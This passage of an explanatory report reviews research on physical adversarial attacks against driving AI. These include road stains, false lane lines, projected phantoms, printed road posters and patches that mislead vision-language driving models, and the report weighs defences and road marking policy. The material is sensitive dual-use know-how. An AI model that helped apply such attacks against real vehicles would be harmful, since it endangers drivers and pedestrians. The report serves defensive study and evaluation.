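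The scores are also hard to apply to real roads because the test pictures came from a simulator. LaneATT detectors trained on three collections of real road pictures had F1 scores of 77% to 97% on the kind of picture they were trained on, but only 48% to 58% on the LanEvil++ test set. The illusions caused some of that difference. But further training on clean LanEvil++ pictures raised the scores by 9 to 15 points, so some of it came from the change to simulated pictures.

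The driving tests in CARLA covered eight scenes, two from each group, and counted a deviation of more than 0.285 m within 2.5 seconds as a failure. This distance is Sato and colleagues' margin for a narrow local road, so a car could exceed it on a highway without leaving its lane. Road damage had reduced the lane detectors' accuracy on still images the least, but with road damage in the driving tests, OpenPilot exceeded the limit in 92.31% of frames. In the tyre-mark scene, OpenPilot hit a wall.

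LMDrive, which drives with the help of a language model, had a failure rate of 77.5% with illusions and 11.25% without them. LMDrive also uses lidar, according to *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), so a second sensor did not prevent the failures. The rates must be based on something other than whole runs, perhaps frames as in the OpenPilot test, because eight scenes repeated five times make 40 runs, and 11.25% of 40 is 4.5.

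The production cars in the FHWA's track tests stayed in their lane past imitation skid marks in every run, so the simulated crash isn't necessarily typical of cars on the road. But the simulated marks may have been more severe, and the simulation and track tests used different cars and software.

Zhang and colleagues ran their last tests, which they call real-world case studies, with two small robots on a tabletop model of a road. One robot steered with LaneATT and moved at 0.2 m per second. It completed 32 of 40 runs on a clean road and nine of 40 with shadows or imitation road damage. The other used a vision-language system built on Dolphins and completed 23 of 40 runs on a clean road and four with these illusions. Both robots did much worse with illusions, but a robot that crashes in 17 of 40 runs without any is a poor stand-in for a car. The published totals also combine shadows with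 road damage, so they don't show how much the surface marks contributed.

To reduce these errors, the team took regions of difficult pictures where a detector's attention did not match the true lanes and mixed them into the detector's training pictures. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.23 percentage points in two lane detectors, while most other training methods gained less than 1.5. For vision-language models, the team also added fixed text before each question, directing attention to misleading road features. Together the two changes raised the GPT score by 3.82 points. The team did not report driving tests of either change, so the gains may not lead to safer steering.

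### What carries over to newer systems

There is little direct evidence on how road marks affect the newest designs because most recent attacks on these designs use other kinds of pattern. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes printed patches meant to make general-purpose vision-language models respond as if they had seen a stop sign. Asked what a moving car should do next, LLaVA gave the attacker's intended answer in 38.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 37.4% and QVQ-Plus in 23.3%. Choosing an answer from a list is very different from steering a car, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) puts posters on the road, but they are meant to make a car detect an obstacle, not a lane.

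*Off the Rails* (2026) suggests that newer planners may also fail in a different way. It used recorded drives to test patches against planners that generate possible paths and then score them. In a representative drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions in the planned paths, while the rates of leaving the road and driving the wrong way stayed at 0%. The patches were not lane markings, so road marks may not have the same effect. If they did, lateral deviation, the usual measure in lane attacks, would not capture the main danger.

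The weakness these systems are most likely to share with lane detectors is their reliance on cues that usually show where the road goes. Boloor and colleagues' model steered away from black lines as if they were a kerb, and MapTR drew a straight edge because roads usually have one on both sides. A system without a lane detector can make the same kind of mistake as Tesla's old detector did with stickers, and the mistake is harder to find because the system may not output a line to inspect. Training on more varied roads helps, but it did not remove the problem in the studies that tried it.

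Specific patterns are less likely to work across different driving systems. The black lines worked on two models in one simulator, and the roadside attack was less effective when the team switched to another map network. A stain pattern calculated for an old version of OpenPilot may have no effect on an end-to-end model trained on different roads.

Researchers have shown the crashes only on research models, on small robots, or on OpenPilot in a simulator. The closest result on a full-size car is still the Honda Civic that followed two strips of sunlight, in a lane too narrow for it. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* calls the robustness of vision-language drivers to physical attacks "unclear", and *AD²* (2026) notes that researchers who attack driving systems still rarely use closed-loop tests. For paint and salt, the missing experiment is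 to have a full-size car with a current end-to-end or vision-language model steer itself past real marks on a closed road.

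## Road marks and obstacle detection

Road marks can cause steering failures, and they might also affect braking. The software may mistake a flat mark for a solid object and brake unnecessarily, or marks may cause it to miss a real object. A lane error may also steer the car towards a solid object, and braking may then fail to prevent a collision.

The strongest evidence is for needless braking. A production Tesla once braked for a flat image on the road, although the image was projected, not painted. There is little evidence that marks hide real objects, and a track test of poor lane lines found no effect on braking. A lane error did lead to a fatal collision in Mountain View, but nobody had tampered with the lines there. None of the studies cited here tested salt, so they don't show whether it can create or hide an obstacle.

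### Why a flat picture can look solid

A camera records the direction light comes from but not the distance it has travelled. Suppose a camera is 1.4 m above a level road and an object 0.7 m tall stands 20 m ahead. The line of sight over the top of the object drops 0.7 m in the first 20 m and another 0.7 m in the next 20 m, so it meets the road 40 m from the camera. A flat picture on the road stretching from 20 m to 40 m therefore covers the same part of the image as the object.

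In general, a point at height *t* and distance *d* appears this many pixels below the horizon:

v = f (h − t) / d

Here *h* is the height of the camera and *f* is its focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, the bottom of the object appears 1,000 × 1.4 / 20 = 70 pixels below the horizon, and its top appears 1,000 × 0.7 / 20 = 35 pixels below the horizon. The far edge of the flat picture also appears 1,000 × 1.4 / 40 = 35 pixels below the horizon.

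A flat picture on the road can match only low objects. To imitate something 1.05 m tall, the picture would have to reach 80 m ahead. A flat picture on a level road cannot imitate the full height of an adult, because the line of sight over the person's head never meets the road. Software may still report a person if the shape on the road looks enough like one.

Once the car moves, the two cases separate. This table shows how far below the horizon the top of the object and the far edge of the picture appear as the car approaches:

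| Distance driven | Top of upright object | Far edge of flat picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 35 pixels | 35 pixels |
| 5 m | 47 pixels | 40 pixels |
| 10 m | 70 pixels | 47 pixels |

At 45 mph (72 km/h), the car covers the first 5 m in a quarter of a second. In that time, a camera running at 20 frames per second takes five frames.

A vehicle with two cameras can distinguish a real object from a picture on the road without moving. If the cameras are 0.3 m apart, a point 20 m away shifts by 1,000 × 0.3 / 20 = 15 pixels between their images, and a point 40 m away shifts by 7.5. The top of a real object shifts as much as its foot, but the far edge of a picture, at 40 m, shifts half as much as the near edge, at 20 m. Lidar measures distance directly, so a pulse aimed just below the top of the object returns from 20 m if the object is real and from almost 40 m if it is a picture.

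These cues help only if the software uses them well. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes textures that make neural networks misjudge distance even with two cameras, causing a driving system to miss obstacles. The textures covered the object itself, not the road.

### A Tesla that braked for a projection

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested whether commercial systems would treat flat images, which they call phantoms, as real. They used a Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns the driver, and a Tesla Model X with two generations of the company's driver-assistance computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3.

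On a closed road, the team projected a pedestrian onto the asphalt and drove the HW 2.5 Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car detected a pedestrian and braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). In other tests, the Mobileye gave false notifications for a projected road sign, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car for a stop sign that appeared briefly in an advertisement on a screen. Those results are less relevant here because real road signs are also flat.

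The pedestrian test shows that a production car could brake for a flat image on the road. But it was one demonstration at low speed, the car slowed by only 4 mph, and the hardware is now several generations old. A projection also differs from paint because it adds light to the scene and fades in sunshine.

The Tesla was moving and had radar and ultrasonic sensors, so it had ways to check the image. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for what its camera detects even if no other sensor confirms it. If the software used radar mainly for moving objects, as carmakers typically do, a missing radar echo would have been weak evidence that nothing was there.

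The team also blames training. Object detectors learn from pictures of real things, with no flat copies labelled as fake, so they learn to match shapes and colours but not to check whether an object is solid.

To detect phantoms, the team built GhostBusters, a set of four small neural networks that examine an object's light, surface, surroundings and depth. The depth network uses the shift of pixels from one picture to the next, the motion cue in the table above. A fifth network combines the results. With the alarm threshold set so that no genuine sign in the test set counted as fake, GhostBusters recognised 99.4% of phantom signs, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task.

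The test set contained 5,108 images. If half showed genuine signs and none caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 / 2,554, or about one in 850, at the 95% confidence level. A car that passes thousands of signs would need a lower rate than the test could establish.

GhostBusters would also need changes to detect paint, because the team trained it on road signs filmed at night and its light network relies on projections being unusually bright. Its depth network seems the most useful against a painted picture, since that is as flat as a projected one.

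### Printed posters and 3D detectors

More recent research uses printed images, which work in daylight. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, a team from Xi'an Jiaotong University designed posters that resemble ordinary road surface but make software report a vehicle. The team targeted six versions of camera-based 3D detectors, which estimate objects' positions in space, not just in the image.

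The team first added the posters to recorded drives from nuScenes. An attack succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 m of the poster's centre. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six detectors:

| Image on the road | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2–1.5% |
| Random pattern | 1.4–8.0% |
| Photograph of a real vehicle | 6.3–45.1% |
| Poster resembling road surface | 37.3–62.6% |
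| Conspicuous abstract poster from earlier work | 82.6–92.7% |

One detector reported an object for almost half of the photographs, even though nobody had designed them to fool a network. The low detection rates for random patterns suggest that a plain patch of salt or paint would seldom have the same effect, but the team did not test one.

The road-like posters would succeed less often in traffic than their reported rates suggest, for several reasons. The team counted any detection with a confidence above 0.1, which is probably too low a threshold for emergency braking. It also tuned the posters to each scene. Against one detector, tuned posters succeeded in 62.6% of attempts, compared with 23.4% for posters taken at random from the same generator. Posters also transferred poorly between detectors of different designs, with success rates as low as 2.4%.

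Two of the six detectors combined eight consecutive pictures, so they could have used motion. The posters still succeeded against them in 49.1% and 39.1% of attempts. However, the method, as described, adds the poster to one picture at a time, so the earlier pictures may not have shown it.

For the physical test, the team printed a poster, laid it on the ground and trained a detector for its own camera. The detector detected a nonexistent object in 170 of 344 attempts in sunlight (49.4%), 78 of 276 in shade (28.3%) and 57 of 292 indoors (19.5%). The team did not test rain or darkness, and suspects the posters would work badly in both.

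No car braked in these experiments. The researchers note that a driving system would probably dismiss an object that appears in only one or two pictures. If each picture had an independent 49.4% chance of producing a false object, five pictures in a row would all produce one 2.9% of the time (0.494⁵). The real figure is probably higher because consecutive pictures look alike, but success rates for separate attempts don't measure how long a false object lasts.

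The same problem affects *PHANTOM* (2025), which tested images that look like a particular object only from the right viewpoint. In the CARLA simulator, these images misled object detectors in all frames recorded from 7 to 8 m away in sunny and cloudy weather. At 30 mph, a car crosses that one-metre zone in 0.075 seconds, enough time for a camera running at 20 frames a second to capture one or two frames. The researchers argue that the short warning would force the car to brake hard, but a system that waits for several consistent frames might not react at all.

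### Complaints about shadows

Drivers have reported needless braking on ordinary roads for years. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated such complaints about Teslas and closed the case in 2026. According to The Brake Report, a trade publication, drivers typically described sudden slowing on fast roads in sunny weather, with shadows across the road and nothing else ahead. Most pressed the accelerator to override the brakes. The braking did not bring any car to a complete stop or cause it to leave its lane.

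NHTSA found that the timing of the complaints matched Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Reported incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, with three in 2026 before the investigation closed.

The complaints make it plausible that cars brake for shadows, which, like paint, are flat. But drivers who see nothing ahead except a shadow will naturally blame it, and the reported findings do not establish that shadows caused the braking.

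Needless braking can be dangerous. In 2025, NHTSA stepped up an investigation of false emergency braking in Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, after 347 reports that included 24 crashes. These figures don't show what caused the false braking or link it to road marks.

Carmakers can't solve the problem simply by making the brakes harder to trigger. The earlier calculation for lane lines applies here too. If missing a pedestrian is 20 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real pedestrian exceeds 1 / 21, or about 5%.

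An experimental Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 illustrates the opposite choice. In a presentation for the NTSB, Poland (2022) explains that the system delayed emergency braking because of possible false positives and relied on the backup driver instead. It also failed to classify the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.8 mph (72 km/h) and was more than 80 m from the point of collision. Firm braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 29 m, but it was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

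### Whether marks can hide an object

A road mark might hide an object by making it seem farther away. Software with one camera can estimate distance from the point where an object meets the road. Rearranging the earlier formula for a point at road level gives:

d = f h / v

With the same camera, an object whose base appears 70 pixels below the horizon is 20 m away. If a mark beside the object led the software to place the base at 56 pixels, the estimated distance would be 1,000 × 1.4 / 56 = 25 m, and the car might brake too late.

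*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) briefly describes an existing attack called AdvRM, which disguises a patch as a road marking. The attack exploits the fact that software estimating distance from a single camera relies heavily on the road surface. However, software can misjudge an object's distance and still detect the object, and the description gives no evidence that a car failed to brake.

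Poor lane lines could also interfere with obstacle detection indirectly. *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022) describes an earlier study in which Cummings and Bauchwitz found that cars of the same model responded inconsistently to an orange cone in a construction-zone setting. In many trials a car recognised the cone but did nothing to avoid it, and in many others it did not recognise the cone. The researchers suggested that problems with lane markings may impair detection.

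The team tested this directly in a follow-up. They rented three cars of each of two 2021 models and drove them at 40 mph towards an inflatable pedestrian that was crossing a test track. Half the trials had standard lane lines. In the rest, the lines changed 600 feet (183 m) before the pedestrian, becoming short, curved and irregularly spaced.

Model A never detected the pedestrian in 120 trials, so those trials could not show any effect of the lines. Model B detected the pedestrian in 122 of 123 trials. By one count in the appendix, its three cars braked in 84% of trials with standard lines (53 of 63) and 87% with degraded lines (52 of 60). Other tables differ by a few trials, but none suggests that degraded lines reduced braking. Cummings and colleagues also concluded that the lines did not appear to affect braking.

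If anything, the three cars did slightly better with degraded lines. Each detected the pedestrian from farther away on average, although the difference was not statistically significant. Each car also accelerated once in the presence of the pedestrian, all three times with standard lines. The results depended much more on the car than on the lines, since one car detected the pedestrian far later than the others and often didn't brake.

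The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If the trials are treated as independent, a rough 95% range for the difference in braking runs from 10 percentage points less with degraded lines to 15 points more. The pedestrian was also moving out of the way in time, so failing to brake was not necessarily a dangerous mistake. The team degraded lines but didn't add misleading ones, so the result doesn't cover deliberate false lines.

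### The painted wall

A widely shared video appears to show a picture hiding an obstacle. In March 2025, the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road and sky behind it. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) reports that the Tesla crashed through the wall, while a Lexus with Luminar lidar stopped. Both cars had stopped for a child-sized dummy in an earlier test.

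Critics soon disputed the method. An update to George's article notes that Autopilot appeared to be off during parts of the test, that the test used several takes, and that Luminar promoted the video. The Express Tribune quotes a viewer who claimed that Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software, was never on and that nothing was engaged at the moment of the crash.

Rober had set Autopilot to 40 mph (64 km/h). NDTV reports that he said it switched off 17 frames before impact, though he hadn't touched the pedals. At 30 frames a second, that would be 0.57 seconds, or about 10 m, before impact. Stopping from 40 mph takes about 23 m even with firm braking, so if his account is right, Autopilot was still on when the car became too close to stop in time.

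The video is best treated as a demonstration, since it doesn't establish how often a Tesla would hit such a wall or how Full Self-Driving would respond. It is also weak evidence about road marks, because the picture stood upright and was itself the obstacle. Paint on the asphalt can't cover a wall, so it could hide one only by causing the software to misinterpret a wall that was still in plain view.

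### Steering into something solid

In the remaining case, the car may detect the obstacle correctly but too late. A barrier beside the road is normally no reason to brake, and becomes one only when the car turns towards it. If that happens one second before impact at 65 mph (105 km/h), the barrier is 29 m away along the car's path. Stopping at 7 m/s² takes 60 m. Even if the brakes worked at full strength immediately, the car would still hit the barrier at:

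√(29.1² − 2 × 7 × 29.1) ≈ 20.9 m/s, or about 47 mph

At 28 mph (45 km/h), the car would have 12.5 m left and need 11.2 m to stop, so instant braking could narrowly prevent the collision. Emergency braking never activated in the Camry trials at that speed, but those trials had no road mark or metal barrier.

The Mountain View crash shows that emergency braking can fail to prevent a collision for reasons other than lack of time. Nearly six seconds passed between the car's turn towards the barrier and the impact, far more than after a sudden swerve.

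## Defences: software checks, second sources, road design and the driver

Emergency braking may come too late or not at all, so it is best to deal with a false or bent lane before the car turns. Researchers have written software that checks or corrects the lane detector's output, but have tested it only on stored pictures and in simulation. The defences in use are less specific: maps and lidar in driverless cars, well-kept road markings, and people who can step in.

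### Cleaning the picture

Sato and colleagues tried five ready-made defences against their own dirty road patch. All five alter the camera picture before it reaches the lane detector, in the hope of removing the attacker's pattern while preserving the lane lines. JPEG compression discards fine detail, bit-depth reduction cuts the number of brightness levels, and Gaussian noise adds random speckle. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The fifth uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the picture and then rebuilds it.

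The team applied each method at several strengths to the recorded drives it had used for the attack. Strong settings stopped some attacks but also made the car leave its lane when there was no patch. At settings that did not harm normal driving, the attacks still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios.

Median blurring, for example, can erase a distant lane line but leave a wider stain. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a lane line 10 cm wide and 50 m ahead is 1,000 × 0.1 / 50 = 2 pixels wide in the image. A filter that works on blocks five pixels wide erases it, because most of each block is asphalt. A stain five times as wide at the same distance survives.

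Sato and colleagues note that these filters were meant for digital changes too faint for people to notice, whereas their stain-like patches are visible. The patches also got past the filters without being designed to, so an attacker who knew about the filters would presumably do at least as well. The team suggests adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, but did not try it on a lane detector.

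### Checking each reported line

Another approach examines the lines that the detector reports and leaves the picture unchanged. In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021), Xu, Ju and Wagner added a small second network that labels each reported line as real or fake.

The software first fits a curve to the line. At each point on the curve, it takes a short row of pixels at right angles to the line, then stacks the rows into a narrow image in which even a curved line runs straight up the middle. The second network, which has only three layers, judges this image. It was trained on real lines and on invented curves that start on a real line and drift away from it. The check slowed the whole process from 29.8 to 27 pictures a second.

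The researchers tested it with LaneNet, a published lane detector, on 2,782 road pictures. In one attack, they changed every pixel slightly, as a hacked camera feed might. In two others, they changed the pixels in a single square patch by any amount. One patch had a fixed size in the image, and the other shrank with distance like a real patch on the road. They also made adaptive versions of the attacks, designed to fool the lane detector first and then the check.

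The check can be strict or lenient, and the table shows what each choice costs:

| Real lines wrongly flagged | Whole-image attack missed | Adaptive whole-image attack missed | Adaptive fixed patch missed | Adaptive shrinking patch missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

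The patches were weak attacks, so the check's excellent results against them are less impressive than they look. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the attacker's intended shape, the lines produced by the fixed patch scored only 0.205 and those produced by the shrinking patch 0.082. The whole-image attack scored 0.720. For the patches, the team also gave the check the curve the attacker wanted instead of the curve the detector reported. The patches were much smaller than the dirty road patch, which can cover the whole width of a lane.

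The adaptive attack may not be the strongest possible either. Its two stages run one after the other because the step that straightens the line prevents the usual method from optimising both together. Xu and colleagues list an attack without this limitation as future work.

The check is probably better at catching a bent lane than a false one. When a stain pattern bends the detected lane, the reported curve runs over bare asphalt, and the network has learned to reject such curves. A painted stripe or a row of stickers puts bright material where the detector reports a line, so the straightened image might look much like a real line. Nobody has tested whether the check would reject it.

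### Steering by uncertainty

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), Jiao, Liang and colleagues accepted that some false readings would get through and tried to limit how far the car follows them. Three of the six authors had also worked on the dirty road patch. They noticed that OpenPilot's confidence in its lane lines fell sharply as the car approached a patch, and used this drop as the sign of an attack.

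Once confidence falls below a threshold, the software estimates how far each point on a line might be from its reported position. One part of the estimate, the data uncertainty, comes directly from the network. For the other, the model uncertainty, the software runs the network 20 times on the same picture with a random fifth of its units switched off, and measures how much the answers vary. The two variances add up:

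σ² = σ_data² + σ_model²

If the data uncertainty is 0.2 m and the model uncertainty 0.3 m, the total is √(0.04 + 0.09) = 0.36 m. For a left line reported 1.8 m away, the planner then uses the cautious position of 1.8 − 0.36 = 1.44 m. It does the same on the right, gives more weight to the less uncertain line, and blends the resulting path with OpenPilot's original one:

y = (1 − c) y_cautious + c y_original

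Here *c* is the detector's confidence. With *c* at 0.3, if the original path runs 0.9 m to the left and the cautious one 0.2 m, the car aims for 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 m to the left. The software also keeps its last seven readings and uses the one with the highest confidence. It brakes hard if the car is going too fast.

On recorded highway pictures, the method reduced the sideways drift by about two thirds, from more than 1.5 m. In the LGSVL simulator, the unmodified software drifted 0.8 to 1.2 m and the modified version 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55% to 91% depending on the patch. The largest remaining drift, 0.4 m, would keep a car within a highway lane, where it has 0.735 m to spare, but would put it over the line on a narrow local road, where the margin is 0.285 m.

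Seven readings cover only 0.35 seconds. A patch that stays in view for longer fills the whole memory with false readings, so the memory alone cannot prevent a swerve that takes 0.9 seconds. The alarm has a more serious weakness, because an attacker who knew about it could look for a pattern that bends the detected lane while keeping confidence high. Jiao and colleagues did not test such an attack or report how often worn paint or glare would trigger the hard braking on ordinary roads.

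Newer detectors have other ways to steady their output. For example, the detector in *Efficient Sequential Neural Network with Spatial-Temporal Attention and Linear LSTM* (Patil, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses five consecutive images at once. This can help when a passing lorry hides a line, but a misleading mark on the road would normally appear in all five images.

### What false alarms cost

Attacks on lane lines are so rare that almost every alarm will be false. At 20 pictures a second, a car processes 72,000 pictures an hour. Even a check that is wrong only once in a million pictures therefore gives a false alarm every:

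1,000,000 / 72,000 ≈ 13.9 hours

Someone who drives for an hour a day would get one about every two weeks. A million cars driven that much would produce 72,000 a day. A brief chime that often might be acceptable, but hard braking on a motorway would not be.

The lane check falls far short of this level. If it examines two lines in every picture and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, it produces two false flags a second. At a false-flag rate of 1%, it produces one every 2.5 seconds and misses half of the adaptive whole-image attacks.

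Waiting until the check has flagged the same line in several consecutive pictures would prevent most false alarms if errors were independent, but consecutive pictures show nearly the same road. With independent errors, the probability of five in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million, which is roughly one false alarm every 44 hours for each line. If a worn line that triggers one false flag instead has a 90% chance of triggering the next, 0.05 × 0.9⁴ = 3.3% of pictures still complete a run of five, so waiting helps very little. It also takes a quarter of a second, during which the car is being steered off course.

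An error rate of one in a million is also hard to demonstrate. By the usual statistical rule, a check would have to process about three million independent pictures without an error, which is 42 hours of driving if every picture counts as independent. The 2,782 pictures used to test the lane check amount to two minutes and 19 seconds of driving. The network that detects projected phantoms, described earlier, has the same problem.

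### Maps, lidar and the traffic ahead

A second source of information helps most when the mark that misleads the camera does not affect it. Sato and colleagues discuss stored maps and lidar as candidates but tested neither.

A car with a detailed map can compare the lines it detects with those on the map. This could expose a false lane, a bent lane or a ring of salt, since none of them changes the map. But the comparison depends on how accurately the car estimates its own position and heading. A heading error of one degree puts a line 30 m ahead about half a metre out of place.

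Suppose that the car's position on the map and the camera's measurement of a line each have a typical error of 0.1 m. The typical difference between the two is then:

√(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 m

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a false-alarm rate of one in a million pictures requires a threshold 4.9 times as large, or 0.69 m. That is slightly less than the margin on a highway and more than twice the margin on a narrow local road. The errors are invented, but in practice too, a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms may let through a shift large enough to matter.

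When Sato and colleagues wrote, driver-assistance systems generally did not use such maps, because mapping every road takes so much work. Maps also become outdated when the road changes. At roadworks, software that always gave the map priority over the new lines could steer by a lane that no longer existed.

Lidar should help against strips of sunlight and stains that lack the glass beads in road paint, but not against a false line made with road-marking paint. Snow may also interfere with it, as the Finnish recordings suggested. Sato and colleagues put the cost at 4,000 dollars or more per sensor and noted that driver-assistance systems generally did not use it. Prices have since fallen sharply, and many cars now sold in China have lidar.

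Software could also check lane lines against the path of the vehicle ahead, giving less weight to any line that vehicle drives straight over. This would help most where a false lane leads off the road, but it fails if the vehicle ahead is changing lanes, or if it uses the same software and makes the same mistake. The dirty road patch is aimed at cars with at least five to nine seconds of clear road ahead (145 to 260 m at 65 mph), so there may be no vehicle close enough to be useful.

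### Posts beside a snow-covered road

Objects at the roadside have the advantage that paint and salt on the asphalt don't move them. Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025), in *SnowyLane*, used the white posts along German rural roads to find lanes that snow had hidden. German standards place these posts half a metre outside the edge line and make each lane 3.5 m wide. If a pair of posts is 8 m apart, the number of lanes is:

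(8 − 1) / 3.5 = 2

The software detects the posts, draws a smooth curve through those on each side of the road, and moves the curves inwards to where the lines should be. A car in the middle of the right-hand lane should have the edge line 1.75 m to its right and a post at 2.25 m. If the camera reported a line only 0.6 m away, that line would be more than a metre from the position calculated from the posts.

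The team built a dataset of 80,000 simulated images, a quarter of them in summer and the rest with one of three levels of snow. The table gives results for the heaviest snow, where neither lines nor asphalt were visible. A point counts as correct in the accuracy figure only if it lies within 10 cm of its true position.

| Method | Accuracy after summer training | Accuracy after winter training |
|---|---|---|
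| Lane detector SCNN | 0% | 28% |
| Lane detector UFLD | 14% | 14% |
| Posts, by camera (YOLOv5) | 0% | 74% |
| Posts, by lidar (PV-RCNN) | 74% | 74% |

The camera software trained in summer had learned to find white posts against green fields and found none against snow. Lidar was unaffected because it measures shape and distance. When the team added falling snow, the winter-trained camera method's accuracy dropped from 74% to 12%, while the lidar method's stayed at 72%.

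The post-based methods did less well on a safety score that also counts how far ahead a system detects the lane. SCNN scored 0.98 after winter training, the camera method 0.96 and the lidar method 0.91. The posts stand about 30 m apart, so the software often detected only the next one. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in just over two seconds. The team could extend the curve another 10 m before the errors became too large.

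Gamerdinger and colleagues tested their method only on simulated roads built to one country's standards, and they had a simulated depth camera to locate the posts detected in the camera images. A real depth camera would probably locate them less precisely. They tested the method with snow, but not with salt or false lines. It should work for those too, but only on roads that have posts and keep their standard layout. It would fail in a temporary lane at roadworks or on a city street without posts.

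### Lines painted for cameras

Road authorities can make the real lines easier to detect, even though they can't remove every stray mark. In *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps, using a closed course and a highway in Texas and public roads in Minnesota.

The condition of the paint seemed to matter more than its width. On the closed course, cameras generally detected markings better when they reflected more light back towards the headlamps. On a Minnesota interstate, cameras detected an old 4-inch (10 cm) line much better after it was repainted at the same width. Lines 6 inches (15 cm) wide performed about as well as 4-inch lines at night. By day on the closed course they performed worse, which surprised the researchers. On public roads, the wider lines did slightly better, but the difference was not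 statistically significant.

Longer dashes and shorter gaps also helped. Minnesota's standard is a 10-foot dash followed by a 40-foot gap, so paint covers 20% of the line. The researchers recommend a 12.5-foot dash and a 37.5-foot gap, which raises the share to 25% and keeps the 50-foot cycle. The state's transportation department, MnDOT, notes that crews can make this change without resurfacing the road. On pale concrete, a black stripe after each white one improved detection in both states.

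These results mostly come from a camera system that reports how well it detects each line. The researchers also drove four cars with driver assistance over more than 30 stretches of road around Minneapolis. The differences in dash length and contrast had no visible effect on the driving, but the cars did react to missing lines and to lines meant for other traffic.

Most of the trouble occurred at turning lanes and slip roads. Where no dotted line continued the edge of the main lane, the Ford, the Tesla and the newer of two Toyotas sometimes drifted towards the opening or entered it. The older Toyota could only warn the driver. Dotted lines significantly improved a test vehicle's position at exit ramps, but not at left-turn lanes.

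At one large junction, dotted guide lines for traffic turning out of a side street ran diagonally across the test cars' lane. The Ford's system switched itself off. The Tesla jerked during the day, and at night it began to follow the lines before correcting itself. At a pavement test site beside Interstate 94, where dashed lines crossed the lane, the Tesla and the newer Toyota followed an edge line towards barriers instead of crossing the dashes to the right, and the drivers had to take over.

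This study is some of the best evidence that production cars still follow lines not meant for them. Nobody designed these lines to mislead a car, and the cars had clear paint to follow. But the published results are observers' notes from a few drives, not every car was driven at every site, and the study does not show how often each mistake would recur.

The researchers recommend leaving a gap in the guide lines where they cross lanes going straight on. They also suggest painting diagonal stripes in long or wide gores, so that the car's system switches off instead of steering between the two edge lines. In their tests, the systems usually avoided crossing well-kept lines into a gore, but could drive along it once inside. Something similar happened in Mountain View, where the gore had no stripes.

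Better paint makes the real lane lines easier to detect but does not remove misleading marks. Pike and colleagues expect wider lines to help where old markings, pavement joints or glare compete with the real lines, but they had no worn 6-inch lines to test. Sato and colleagues' patches worked on roads with clear lines, so good paint is unlikely to stop that kind of deliberate attack.

### What road authorities recommend

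The main American rulebook for road signs and markings is the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, or MUTCD. In 2020, the federal highway agency proposed requiring 6-inch lines on freeways and on other roads with speed limits above 40 mph. According to Pike and colleagues, the agency dropped the requirement from the 2023 edition after objections about cost. Some agencies had warned that they might stop marking roads where lines were optional. The new edition requires dotted lines across exit ramps but leaves them optional at entrance ramps.

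The manual also has a new part on automated vehicles, which is non-binding guidance. According to the Maryland Department of Transportation (2024), it recommends 6-inch lines, more contrast, and raised markers only to supplement paint. Texas's version of the manual, from TxDOT, states that it does not set maintenance levels or minimum pavement conditions for automated vehicles. A separate federal rule from FHWA (2022) does set minimum levels of reflectivity for lane lines. The agency based them on what human drivers need, but expects automated systems to benefit too.

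For long-term roadworks, Caltrans (2026) tells crews to remove outdated markings as soon as practicable, which is the recommendation most relevant to false lines. It warns that partly removed lines and scars in the pavement can cause automated systems to misjudge the vehicle's position. Shaon, Orlova and Jackson (2024), in *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*, recorded similar mistakes on public roads, including one in which a system detected a pavement joint as a lane marking and another involving a raised kerb.

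Removing old lines matters because a leftover line can agree with an outdated map. If crews move a lane 2 m to the right but leave the old paint visible, the camera and the map may both indicate the old lane, and a check that compares them finds no disagreement. If crews remove the old paint cleanly, the camera's lane conflicts with the outdated map, and the check can detect the problem.

### The driver's few seconds

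Manufacturers rely on the driver to catch whatever these measures miss. Sato and colleagues allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to react, the lowest of the official figures they considered. British guidance and the American National Safety Council both use three seconds. The dirty road patch took effect in only about 0.9 seconds, so even an attentive driver is a poor defence against a sudden swerve.

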